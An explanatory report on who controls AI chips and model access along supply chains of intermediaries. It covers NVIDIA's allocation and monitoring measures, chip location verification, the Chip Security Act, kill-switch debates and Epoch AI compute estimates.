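# Who controls AI chips and models when access passes through intermediaries

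## The layers between an AI chip and its user

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that can do the very large number of simultaneous calculations needed to train and run AI models. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games. The leading designer, the American company NVIDIA, has more than 80% of the market for GPUs used in AI, according to estimates in *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a study by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

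Very few people who use AI own the chip it runs on or know where that chip is. They reach it through a chain of companies that buy, house and rent out chips, or that sell access to models running on them. The US government and AI developers care who those users are. The government has restricted exports of certain advanced chips to China since August 2022, according to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Review* (2026), and developers set terms on who may use their models. How much of the chain a government or developer can see, and what it can stop there, depends on what each company in between does and passes on.

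A layer is one organisation in the chain, or one function in it that a separate organisation could perform. An intermediary is an organisation that obtains chips, computing capacity or model access from one party and supplies them to another.

### From the design to the end user

The first layer is the chip's designer, such as NVIDIA. NVIDIA designs the circuits and writes the software that lets programs use the chip, but it is "fabless", meaning that it leaves the manufacturing to other companies. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others, which is either Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) or Samsung. Designers have little choice of foundry. The OECD reports that TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators rely on the company's technology. The foundry produces wafers, thin discs of silicon that each carry many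 chips, and other contractors package, assemble and test the chips.

A server builder then mounts the chips in computers, along with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. One recent NVIDIA design joins 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in a single liquid-cooled system. Some buyers deal with the builder directly. Others buy from a distributor, which can resell the machines without ever turning them on.

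The machines need a building with cooling and a large electricity supply. A data-centre landlord provides the space and power to a tenant, usually a cloud operator, which installs its own computers, keeps them running and rents them out over a network. The biggest operators are hyperscalers, cloud and internet companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that own very large fleets of data centres. A neocloud is a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, often in buildings it does not own. CoreWeave, a neocloud, ran 43 data centres at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and has only recently begun to develop its own sites.

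A capacity reseller rents machines from an operator and supplies time on them to somebody else. It can be a small broker or a hyperscaler. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. That figure does not show whether Microsoft ran its own products on the machines or passed the capacity on to its cloud customers.

A model developer uses machine time to train a model. Training produces the weights, a file of numbers that determines how the model responds. The developer can publish the weights for anyone to run, or keep them private and sell answers from a running copy. The seller may also be a model platform, a cloud service that sells access to several developers' models with their permission, or a router, which forwards a customer's request to one of several companies running models. An application company then builds a product around the answers,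 such as a program that summarises meetings. The last layer is the end user, the person or organisation whose purposes the chips or the model ultimately serve.

Real chains skip layers, and one firm often fills several. NVIDIA counts cloud companies and model makers among both its direct customers, who buy from it, and its indirect customers, who buy through another company. NVIDIA is also further down the chain itself, as an investor in CoreWeave and one of its customers. Under a deal that the OECD describes, NVIDIA must buy, through 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave doesn't sell.

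Some lists have fewer layers. NVIDIA's has five: energy, chips and systems, infrastructure, models, and applications. It works as a picture of the industry, but it has no separate layer for the distributors, landlords, resellers and routers, where chips or access change hands. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives intermediaries their own role but groups chip manufacturing, data centres and cloud services under "infrastructure". *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) separates the party that creates a model from the party that hosts it, and the developers of computing infrastructure from its hosts. This distinction matters more for control, because a developer whose model runs on someone else's machines depends on that host for much of what it knows about how the model is used.

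### Renting a machine and paying for a model

Two quite different things go by the name of access to AI computing, and much confusion about control comes from running them together.

A customer who rents a machine can log in to one computer, or to thousands wired together, and load its own software, data and choice of model. The bill depends on how much capacity the customer takes and for how long, regardless of what it runs. Most of CoreWeave's customers sign multi-year "take-or-pay" contracts, which require them to pay for the agreed capacity even if they don't use it, but CoreWeave also rents machines on demand. Its main service runs on "bare metal", without a hypervisor, the software layer that cloud companies often use to divide one computer among several customers. Customers work directly on the hardware, while separate processors handle networking and keep customers' work separate.

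A customer who pays for model access sends a request, usually some text, to a model that another company runs and gets an answer back, without ever logging in to the machine. The seller typically charges by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. The weights stay with whoever runs the model. The customer can change the model's behaviour only as far as the seller allows, and the seller can refuse a single request or close the account.

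The two sellers can therefore learn different things. A company that rents out machines can measure how hard the chips are working and how much data goes in and out, but it doesn't need to know what the work is for. A company that runs a model ordinarily has to process the text of each request to answer it. Unlike a customer who buys answers, a customer who has a copy of a model's weights on a rented machine doesn't need anyone's agreement for each use, and the model's developer may not know that the copy is running.

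A model host owns or rents machines and sells answers from the models it runs on them. The chip maker and any companies between it and the host sell hardware or machine time, while the host and any companies between it and the end user sell answers. An application company that buys through a router may therefore have no contract with the cloud operator whose chips process its requests, and may never learn that operator's name. Some companies sell both machine time and answers. CoreWeave rents out machines, and since buying the software company Weights & Biases in 2025 it has also offered a service that runs models for customers.

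### The separate powers that make up control

Control over chips comes in two broad forms. Physical control is the power to decide where chips are, who can touch them and whether they are switched on. Usage control is the power to decide who may run what on the chips, or who may use a model and for what. Each form consists of narrower powers, and a company can hold one of these without the others.

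Whoever holds legal title to a machine owns it and can sell or move it, subject to any promises made to renters and lenders. Someone else may have custody, meaning the machine is in their building. CoreWeave buys its own equipment but leases or licenses the space that houses it, and tells investors that "we do not control the operation of these third-party facilities". Its landlords have no say over any computation, but they have a good deal of physical control. At some sites the landlord is in charge of the generators and fuel tanks, so after a power cut CoreWeave could have to wait for both the utility and the landlord to restore power. CoreWeave also lists the risk that a building's owner might end the contract or shut the site.

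Administrator access is the ability to log in with full rights, restart a machine, install software on it and create or delete accounts. It includes both physical control, such as restarting a machine, and control over use, such as deciding who may log in. Customers who rent bare-metal servers get much of this power for the length of the contract.

When chips are scarce, a supplier can exercise control by choosing which customers to serve. A chip maker exercises physical control when it decides, before delivery, who will receive its chips. A cloud operator exercises usage control when it decides which customers can use its last free machines. CoreWeave buys from its suppliers through individual purchase orders and has no long-term contract that guarantees it capacity. A supplier that objected to CoreWeave's conduct could therefore decline its next order, but this would not affect the machines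 already running.

Contract terms mostly govern use. They can forbid certain purposes, resale, or access from certain countries. Customers can also use them to constrain their suppliers. CoreWeave's current customers have specified NVIDIA GPUs in their contracts, so the renters have determined which designer's chips this cloud operator installs. But a contract term binds only the parties who signed it, and it is of little use to a seller that never learns of the breach.

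Financing rights are easy to overlook because they are rarely exercised. CoreWeave pays for most of its expansion with asset-level debt, which is borrowing tied to particular equipment and the related customer contracts. The lender normally has no part in running the machines. If the borrower defaults, though, the lender may be able to claim the equipment or the income from it, and so gain a say over where the chips go. NVIDIA's obligation to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity is less drastic, but it can also give NVIDIA the use of chips it has already sold.

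Finally, suspending an account is the simplest form of usage control. It is quick to impose and easy to reverse, but it applies to the direct customer. If a developer suspends a router, every customer of that router loses access to the model through it, including those who did nothing wrong.

### A short chain and a long one

Depth is the number of independent organisations between two points in a chain. For example, the depth between a chip designer and an end user is nine if the chain runs through a foundry, a server builder, a distributor, a landlord, a cloud operator, a capacity reseller, a model developer, a router and an application company, all independent. It would be ten if the router bought its access through a model platform.

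Google can handle nearly all of these layers alone. It designs its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and runs its own data centres, which power its AI assistant, Gemini. The OECD calls a firm that designs chips for its own products and services a "systems company". Such firms still outsource manufacturing, so if a single foundry does the work, the depth is one rather than zero. The table compares this arrangement with a chain of separate companies in which the cloud operator owns the machines and leases the building, as CoreWeave does. The table is simplified, because individual contracts can shift any of these powers from one company to another.

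| Power | Form of control | Google serving Gemini | A separate company at each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal title | Physical | Google | Cloud operator |
| Custody | Physical | Google | Landlord for the building, cloud operator for the machines |
| Administrator access | Both | Google | Cloud operator, shared with whoever rents the machine |
| Allocation of scarce supply | Both | Foundry for new chips, Google for its own fleet | Foundry and designer for new chips, cloud operator and reseller for machine time |
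| Contract terms | Mainly usage | Google | Each seller, over its direct customer |
| Financing rights | Physical, after a default | None outside Google, if it pays from its own funds | The cloud operator's lenders |
| Account suspension | Usage | Google | Each seller, over its direct customer |

All the powers still exist in the long chain, but different companies hold them. A company that wants to act on something it cannot reach has to ask or compel the next company to do it.

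The number of layers between a chip and its user depends on the route, and the same company can be part of both short and long routes. An application company that builds on Gemini adds a layer to Google's chain. Google also plans large purchases of NVIDIA's GPUs, according to NVIDIA, and the OECD notes reports that Google is looking to offer its TPUs to other cloud providers. That would lengthen the TPU's chain, which until recently was very short.

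### Visible to whom

Visibility is what a given party can find out about who is using chips or a model, and for what purpose. The term means little unless the party is specified, because the same transaction can be obvious to one party and invisible to another.

The chip maker NVIDIA reports revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters and warns that the end customer and the shipping destination may be elsewhere. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. NVIDIA estimates that 76% of the data-centre part of that revenue traces to end customers based in the United States and Europe. It gives only an estimate, but this is an accounting disclosure, and NVIDIA may well know more about particular shipments than it publishes. Two direct customers, which the accounts do not name, supplied 22% and 14% of the company's revenue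 that year.

A cloud operator is closer to the chips' use and knows who signed the contract and who pays. If the customer is a reseller, though, the name on the contract is the reseller's. CoreWeave's management software also tracks the behaviour of chips, network and storage in real time and can log activity for audits. A model's developer sees requests when it runs the model itself, but may see far less when a platform runs it. A regulator sees what companies must report to it and any records it can legally demand, provided someone kept them.

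Hopkins and colleagues find that users have limited visibility into what happens upstream of them, although large business customers can have real influence over their suppliers. Sheh and Geappen give the example of a medical records tablet whose software update adds an AI-enhanced predictive keyboard. A clinician who has typed on the tablet for years may not at first realise that an AI system now helps write the patient's notes, let alone know whose model it is or where it runs.

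A party may also see data that it does not store. The router OpenRouter handles the full text of the requests it forwards and screens them in transit for child sexual abuse material. By default it does not store prompts or answers, except for material that the screening flags and some requests to designated "Safety Retention" services. With those services, OpenRouter or the company running the model may retain text to prevent abuse. OpenRouter does store metadata on every request, such as its length in tokens and how long the answer took. The companies that receive the forwarded requests have their own retention policies, and OpenRouter does not change its routing rules to match them. An investigator looking for a customer's prompt a month later might find it at the company running the model, at OpenRouter, or not at all.

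## What chip makers can control after a sale

A chip maker that sells a chip gives up title, custody and administrator access. It keeps some influence over the buyer, who will want more chips, needs software for those already installed, and may have made promises about their use. NVIDIA's chips often change hands several times, so this influence has to reach companies that did not buy from NVIDIA directly. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a US Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers containing the company's chips into China. He said the leak was at "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

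### Choosing who gets the chips

While orders exceed supply, a chip maker's strongest control over a customer after a sale comes from deciding who gets future chips, because a customer that wants chips next year has good reason to remain eligible for them.

NVIDIA has preferred to decide for itself whom to serve first. In September 2025 US senators proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required exporters of advanced chips to China and other countries of concern to certify that American buyers had the first chance to purchase. NVIDIA responded that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says 'We never deprive American customers'* (2025) reported. The company then led lobbying that got the measure removed from that year's defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. By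 30 November 2026 NVIDIA was saying it had always supported "first and best access" for customers in the US and allied countries.

Allocation gives a chip maker control only until delivery, because it determines only where a chip goes first. That control is weaker when buyers can get chips elsewhere. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan puts NVIDIA's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers at 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025, as those developers turn to their own chips and to rival suppliers, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A small neocloud has fewer alternatives, especially if its customers specifically ask for NVIDIA chips.

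When chips are scarce, a partner programme gives a chip maker continuing leverage over its customers. Cloud companies that become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners get a public endorsement and preferred access to chips, and NVIDIA can ask for something in return. In Southeast Asia, it now asks applicants to enrol in its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. NVIDIA had not clarified whether existing partners would also have to enrol. This leverage lasts only while a company wants partner status. A company that has enough chips, or can get more from a distributor, can give up the status and keep its machines running.

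### A limit on renting to Chinese companies

A chip maker can also attach conditions to a sale, such as limits on whom the buyer can serve. US rules stop Chinese companies from buying NVIDIA's most advanced chips without a licence, but for years those companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that NVIDIA had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers.

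NVIDIA has not published this condition. Its sales staff and regional managers passed it on verbally, starting in the summer, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* reports that it applies worldwide, but only to new contracts. When AFP asked about the report, NVIDIA neither confirmed nor denied it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, but said US policy encourages cloud providers to build on American infrastructure and win business everywhere they can.

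The accounts differ on what the 51% measures. Tom's Hardware and Yeni Şafak said it referred to services, while TechRadar said revenue. CNBC reported a limit based on chips, saying NVIDIA would not "for now" sell to customers who rent more than 50% of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* carried CNBC's version, which Reuters could not immediately verify.

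A company could pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a cloud company rents 6,000 older GPUs to Chinese customers at $1 an hour each and 4,000 newer ones to everyone else at $2. Chinese customers would rent 60% of the chips but account for only 43% of the revenue.

Even a cloud company that complies can do a lot of business with Chinese customers. If it rents out 10,000 identical GPUs at the same price, 4,900 of them could go to Chinese companies. There is also no public definition of a Chinese customer. A Singaporean reseller might count as non-Chinese even if all its own customers are in Beijing, and the cloud company might not know who those customers are. Still, a Singapore-based cloud provider told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough international customers outside America, and that strict enforcement of the condition would hurt its business.

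The usual remedy for breaking such a promise is a contract claim or a refusal to sell more chips. Export law is broader because its restrictions still apply when a chip changes hands. According to a law firm's advisory on Mondaq, a data-centre operator outside the US can break the law by knowingly buying chips that someone else exported without the required licence. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has also directly restricted large-scale renting to Chinese companies. Chip sellers then warned neoclouds against renting these companies even part of their capacity, according to a CNBC report cited by Outlook India.

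### Visits, refusals and software support

A sales contract gives a chip maker more control when the maker can check that the buyer is complying. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that NVIDIA staff were visiting customers' data centres in Asia, verifying contracts and interviewing end users. NVIDIA used these checks to draw up a "white list" of approved buyers. According to Nair's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown*, more than half of NVIDIA's previous Asian customers, many of them neoclouds, failed the first review, though they could change their practices and reapply. These checks go well beyond reading the name on an order, because an interview with an end user can reveal a party that NVIDIA has no contract with.

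A site visit shows only what was in the building that day. A customer can move machines afterwards, borrow some for the visit, or refuse entry. Machines also often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, as Huang told the Senate committee. An inspector who arrives during that time finds no running chips to query and has to either open the boxes or trust the customer about what is in them. Huang said that one customer, the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, seemed not to want NVIDIA to look at all of its boxes. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that NVIDIA's general counsel put the company on a no-sale list in June 2025.

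A chip maker can refuse further sales without using any technology or going to court. This is a strong threat to a cloud company that plans to expand, but it does not recover chips already delivered. The refused company may also buy through a distributor or under another name.

Smugglers often have no future purchases to lose. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that a shell company or distributor in a third country usually imports the chips legally, then relabels them and ships them on. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the shell company then disappears. TechRadar reported that a rack of NVIDIA's B300 chips costs about $600,000 on the international market, and that one sold in China for about $2.8 million in October 2026. The threat of a ban may deter an established neocloud from seeking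 that gross gain of about $2.2 million a rack, but it won't deter a company that exists for one shipment.

Software gives NVIDIA a continuing link to its customers. A GPU needs a driver, the program that lets an operating system use the chip, and large installations also depend on software libraries, security fixes and technical help. The maker can restrict use in its licence terms, withhold updates or refuse support. But an installed driver keeps working, and users can copy it to other machines. Withholding a security fix leaves a smuggled machine easier to attack but does not stop it from working. Support is harder to copy than software, though a smuggler can hire engineers or ask for help through a company in good standing.

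### Monitoring the fleet

Fleet Intelligence lets NVIDIA learn about chips between visits. NVIDIA presented it in December 2025 as an optional tool to help data-centre operators find faults and save power, and made it generally available in May 2026. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds outside the US would have to use it. The stated purpose is to let them prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department.

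The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads measurements such as power use, temperature, memory errors and how busy each GPU is, and sends them to a service that NVIDIA runs. The agent is "read-only", so it cannot change a server's settings. Its source code is public, so customers can check what it collects.

On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the software also performs attestation, a cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The chip measures its firmware, the software built into it, and adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An NVIDIA server verifies the signature, compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The software can also run on the older Hopper generation, which includes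 the widely smuggled H100, but NVIDIA does not offer attestation for those chips.

This monitoring stops when the operator removes the agent or disconnects the server. NVIDIA then cannot tell whether the machine is broken, switched off, in storage or in China. Missing reports help only if NVIDIA knows which chips should be reporting and sends someone to look for any that are not. NVIDIA has announced no penalty for failing to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and no deadline for installation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

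The software's coverage is also limited. NVIDIA says it covers more than 100,000 GPUs in the field, while the fleet behind NVIDIA's own rental service, DGX Cloud, has hundreds of thousands. The new requirement applies to neoclouds, so it could expose a neocloud whose chips stop appearing in the reports. As announced, it would not cover the shell companies and distributors that Grunewald describes, which don't run clouds.

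### How a chip can prove where it is

An operator can type any address into a form. Location verification aims to replace that claim with a physical measurement, and the method that has drawn the most attention uses the delay in a chip's reply. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and keeps a record of the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
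2. A "landmark" server, in a known and trusted place, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. Because the number is new, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which establishes which chip replied.
5. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the signal has had at most half that time to travel each way:

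maximum distance = signal speed × *t* / 2

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of it. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The fibre figure is more realistic, but only the 1,500 km limit is strict, because a cheat could use a radio link, where signals travel at nearly the speed of light.

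For example, a landmark server in Singapore could check a chip that should be in Johor, the neighboring Malaysian state. If the chip's signed reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, so it cannot be in mainland China or on Hainan, the island in China's far south, which is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit grows to 4,500 km, which takes in much of China. The slower reply would not prove smuggling, because a congested network or an indirect cable route can make a chip look farther away than it is, though never nearer.

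The time the chip takes to sign also affects the result. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the strict limit, so slow or irregular signing makes the result less precise. Landmark servers therefore need to be fairly close to the chips they check.

A smuggler can't fake the chip's location by placing a relay next to the landmark server, because the random number still has to travel to the real chip and back. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake it, because a device in Singapore could then sign on behalf of a chip in Beijing. Disconnecting the chip, or moving it the day after it passes the test, is much easier than extracting the key. The method therefore depends on repeated checks and on some consequence for chips that stop responding.

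Evidence that this way of tracking chips works in practice is encouraging but limited. Transformer reported that by September 2025 the technique already had commercial uses, and that a demonstration for AI security purposes had succeeded on H100 chips. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had argued that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland. The demonstration shows that H100s can be tracked this way, but not that a system could check hundreds of thousands of chips in the data centres of uncooperative owners.

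NVIDIA's method seems to rest on the same principle. According to TechInformed, Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA's software would estimate a chip's location partly from the time it takes to communicate with servers that NVIDIA runs, starting with Blackwell chips. TecnoAndroid noted that NVIDIA has not explained how it will establish location in a BIS audit. Before the new requirement, Tom's Hardware reported that NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. An estimate is enough for managing a fleet of machines, but auditing an owner who may be lying requires a bound on the chip's location that the owner can't fake.

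### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location verification mandatory instead of leaving the decision to NVIDIA. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on advanced chips before export, as TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. The bill would also require chip makers to report credible information about diversion and would direct the department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

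By November 2026 the Senate had included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to include it in the final package. The measure is not yet law, but Congress has passed that package every year for half a century.

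Eastland now describes the requirement as a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism that can prevent diversion. The "or" could matter a great deal, because software that lists an operator's chips is much easier to supply than a signed and timed reply, but also much easier to deceive. If the Commerce Department accepts an inventory alone, something like the current Fleet Intelligence might be enough. If it requires verified location, chip makers may have to set up landmark servers and decide how to handle chips without attestation.

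### A chip in the right place with an unknown user

Even a perfect location check addresses only physical control. Suppose a chip in Johor replies in two milliseconds every hour for a year, showing that it never left the area. During that year, a company in Beijing could still have rented the chip through a reseller and trained a model on it over the internet, without changing the result of any check.

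According to NDTV Profit, the US government accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using NVIDIA chips in East Asian data centres. Chips used this way can still be at the location listed in their export papers.

The rest of Fleet Intelligence's data doesn't identify who is using a chip. A GPU that runs near full power for six weeks may well be training a model, but the agent collects data about the machine, not the name of the company paying for it. NVIDIA also offers the software to cloud tenants, and a tenant that enrolled would identify itself, but one with something to hide has no reason to enroll. To find out who is renting a chip, NVIDIA has to ask the cloud operator, which may know only the name of a reseller.

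### The dispute over remote disabling

None of these measures can stop a chip from working once an unauthorized user has it. Some policymakers and commentators have therefore proposed a "kill switch", which would let the maker or a government disable a chip remotely to reduce the risk of misuse. In August 2025 NVIDIA replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). In December, after Reuters reported on NVIDIA's location software, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* called it unclear whether NVIDIA could disable a chip in a prohibited region.

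Anyone who stole the means of triggering a kill switch, or forced an employee to trigger it, could shut down data centres in many countries at once. Supporters can answer that NVIDIA objects to secret backdoors, whereas buyers could know about a kill switch and inspect its design, but that openness would not remove the danger.

A shutdown command also has to reach the chip, and a smuggler can block it by keeping the chip offline. Designers could get around this by making chips stop working unless they regularly receive signed permission to continue. But a lawful owner could then lose the use of its chips because of a network failure or a mistake by the company that issues the permissions. The security objection seems strongest against a general power to switch off any chip, and weaker against a mechanism that affects only chips whose owners have accepted it.

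Chip makers also worry about losing sales if buyers avoid chips that a foreign government might turn off. In August 2025, for example, Chinese authorities advised companies against using NVIDIA's H20 chip, partly because they feared tracking and remote shutdown, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Inc. Russia. Beijing also wanted to promote domestic chips, so the fear may have been partly a pretext. Advocates of controls can reply that losing Chinese sales is acceptable when the purpose is to keep advanced chips out of China. That reply is less convincing for sales to friendly countries, where buyers would also have to trust Washington not to use the switch against them.

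A law can require location checks without requiring a kill switch, and the Chip Security Act, as Eastland describes it, requires only tracking or monitoring. That distinction may not reassure everyone. Tom's Hardware reported that China's cybersecurity regulator summoned NVIDIA for questioning over the verification functions themselves.

### Renting out chips instead of selling them

A chip maker that rents out its chips instead of selling them can cut off a customer without a kill switch. Google long kept its TPUs in its own data centres and rented out time on them. This lets it track where each chip is, and if a customer breaks the rules, it can close the account and give the machine to someone else. NVIDIA has similar control when it rents out capacity through DGX Cloud, although a chip maker that relies on another company's building or machines shares some of that control with its host.

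Google controls a customer's access to its TPUs for as long as the rental lasts, and it keeps control of the chips afterward. This control is ineffective if Google doesn't know who is using them. A cloud customer can resell capacity or act as a front for another company, and Google can't identify that company just by possessing the hardware. Once it finds out, it can act the same day without asking anyone's permission. If Google places TPUs with other cloud companies, it may have to give up some of this control. If it sells them outright, it will have much the same control as NVIDIA has over the chips it sells.

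Renting out chips is also expensive for the chip maker, which has to pay for buildings and electricity and wait years for its money. A sale brings the money in at once and passes the risk of idle machines to the buyer. NVIDIA's guarantee to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity takes back some of that risk, but it only lets NVIDIA use chips that no other customer wants. When demand is strong and it matters most who gets the chips, there may be no unsold capacity.

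Such a guarantee could still affect which customers a cloud company accepts. The Singapore provider that objected to the 51% condition was worried about replacing its Chinese business. A company whose supplier had promised to pay for unused machines could turn away a questionable customer and lose much less money.

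## Renting and re-renting AI chips

Most companies that need AI chips rent them. A customer can rent space for its own machines, or it can rent whole machines, part of a machine, or a large cluster that someone else keeps running. These arrangements differ in how much control the customer has and what the supplier knows about the work.

### What the customer gets

In colocation, a company puts its own computers in a landlord's building and pays for space, power and cooling together. Even Google uses colocation for extra capacity, according to *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026), an analysis published by an investment firm. The landlord can measure the tenant's electricity use and cut off the power.

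Burch and Margulies find that renting bare machines is now the most popular way to buy AI computing, because AI companies would rather bring their own software than pay extra for a cloud company's. The operator still owns the chips and can usually restart or wipe a server through a separate management connection.

In a managed cluster, the operator also runs the software that divides work among the machines, and it replaces machines that fail. The customer only submits jobs. The operator's staff need administrator access to run the cluster, so they could see much more of the customer's work than they could on bare machines, although contracts and internal rules normally restrict what they look at.

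A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and several customers' virtual machines can share one physical server. Each customer has full rights inside its own virtual machine, but the operator controls the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, and can pause, copy or delete any of them.

Finally, a cloud company can rent machines from another cloud company and re-rent them to its own customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, reports that Microsoft does this with capacity from neoclouds. Some larger neoclouds also sell smaller ones' capacity under their own brand, so a customer may not know whose machines it is using. Burch and Margulies doubt that larger neoclouds will keep doing this, because they have little reason to share revenue once they can build enough clusters themselves.

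The table shows the usual division of powers, which individual contracts can change.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who has administrator access | Who can cut off service | Who knows the end user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space in a landlord's building | The tenant, or a company that leases chips to it | The tenant | The landlord, through power and entry | The tenant; the landlord may know only the tenant |
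| Bare machines | The cloud operator | The customer for software, the operator for hardware management | The operator | The customer; the operator too, if its customer is the end user |
| Managed cluster | The cloud operator | The operator, with narrower rights for the customer | The operator | The customer; the operator may learn more through support work |
| Virtual machines | The cloud operator | The customer inside the virtual machine, the operator beneath it | The operator | The customer; the operator too, if its customer is the end user |
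| Capacity rented on | Usually the first cloud | The first cloud for hardware; the reseller and its customer share the rest | The first cloud for the reseller, the reseller for its customer | The reseller's customer, and perhaps the reseller; the first cloud may know only the reseller |

When a cloud provider rents chips to a reseller, which then rents them to its own customers, a company that can cut off a user may not know who that user is. The cloud provider can switch off any of its machines but may not know whose work is running on them. The reseller can close a customer's account but has no reason to if it doesn't know the customer is acting for somebody else.

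A supplier may not need evidence of misuse to end a rental. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, rents out part of its Colossus data centres to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX securities filing quoted by Willison (2026). In June 2026 Google also agreed to rent SpaceX capacity, at a reduced fee through September and for $920 million a month from October, according to *SpaceX*, an investment newsletter by Robonomics. Google could use those machines for its own models or rent them to others. SpaceX also has a computing lease from Valor, a firm run by a SpaceX board member. SpaceWar put SpaceX's payments under that lease at about $20.2 billion.

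### Counting owners and counting users

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. The unit is the "H100-equivalent", which converts every chip into a number of NVIDIA H100s by comparing their peak speeds at 8-bit arithmetic:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak speed of the chip / peak speed of an H100

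A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100s. Real performance also depends on the task, so two fleets with the same total may not be equally useful.

Epoch AI first estimates how many chips the makers have sold, then assigns them to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It sets ranges for the uncertain inputs and draws from them many times in a Monte Carlo simulation to produce a median and a 90% interval. Epoch AI counts ownership informally, so it can credit a technology company with chips that the company owns jointly with investors, and it can include chips still at a server assembler.

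In its ownership figures, Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that supplies them. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company, Epoch AI counts them under the American company. The figures for China therefore don't measure how much computing power Chinese companies use, which matters for anyone using the figures to judge export controls.

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added estimates of what five leading American developers use for research, training and running models. These are the figures for December 2025:

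| Developer | Median use, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta |
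| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own group |

Developers rarely disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI often bases its estimates on electrical capacity and spending (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). OpenAI is the easiest to estimate because it has disclosed its capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab are much rougher because they depend on how each parent company divides its chips.

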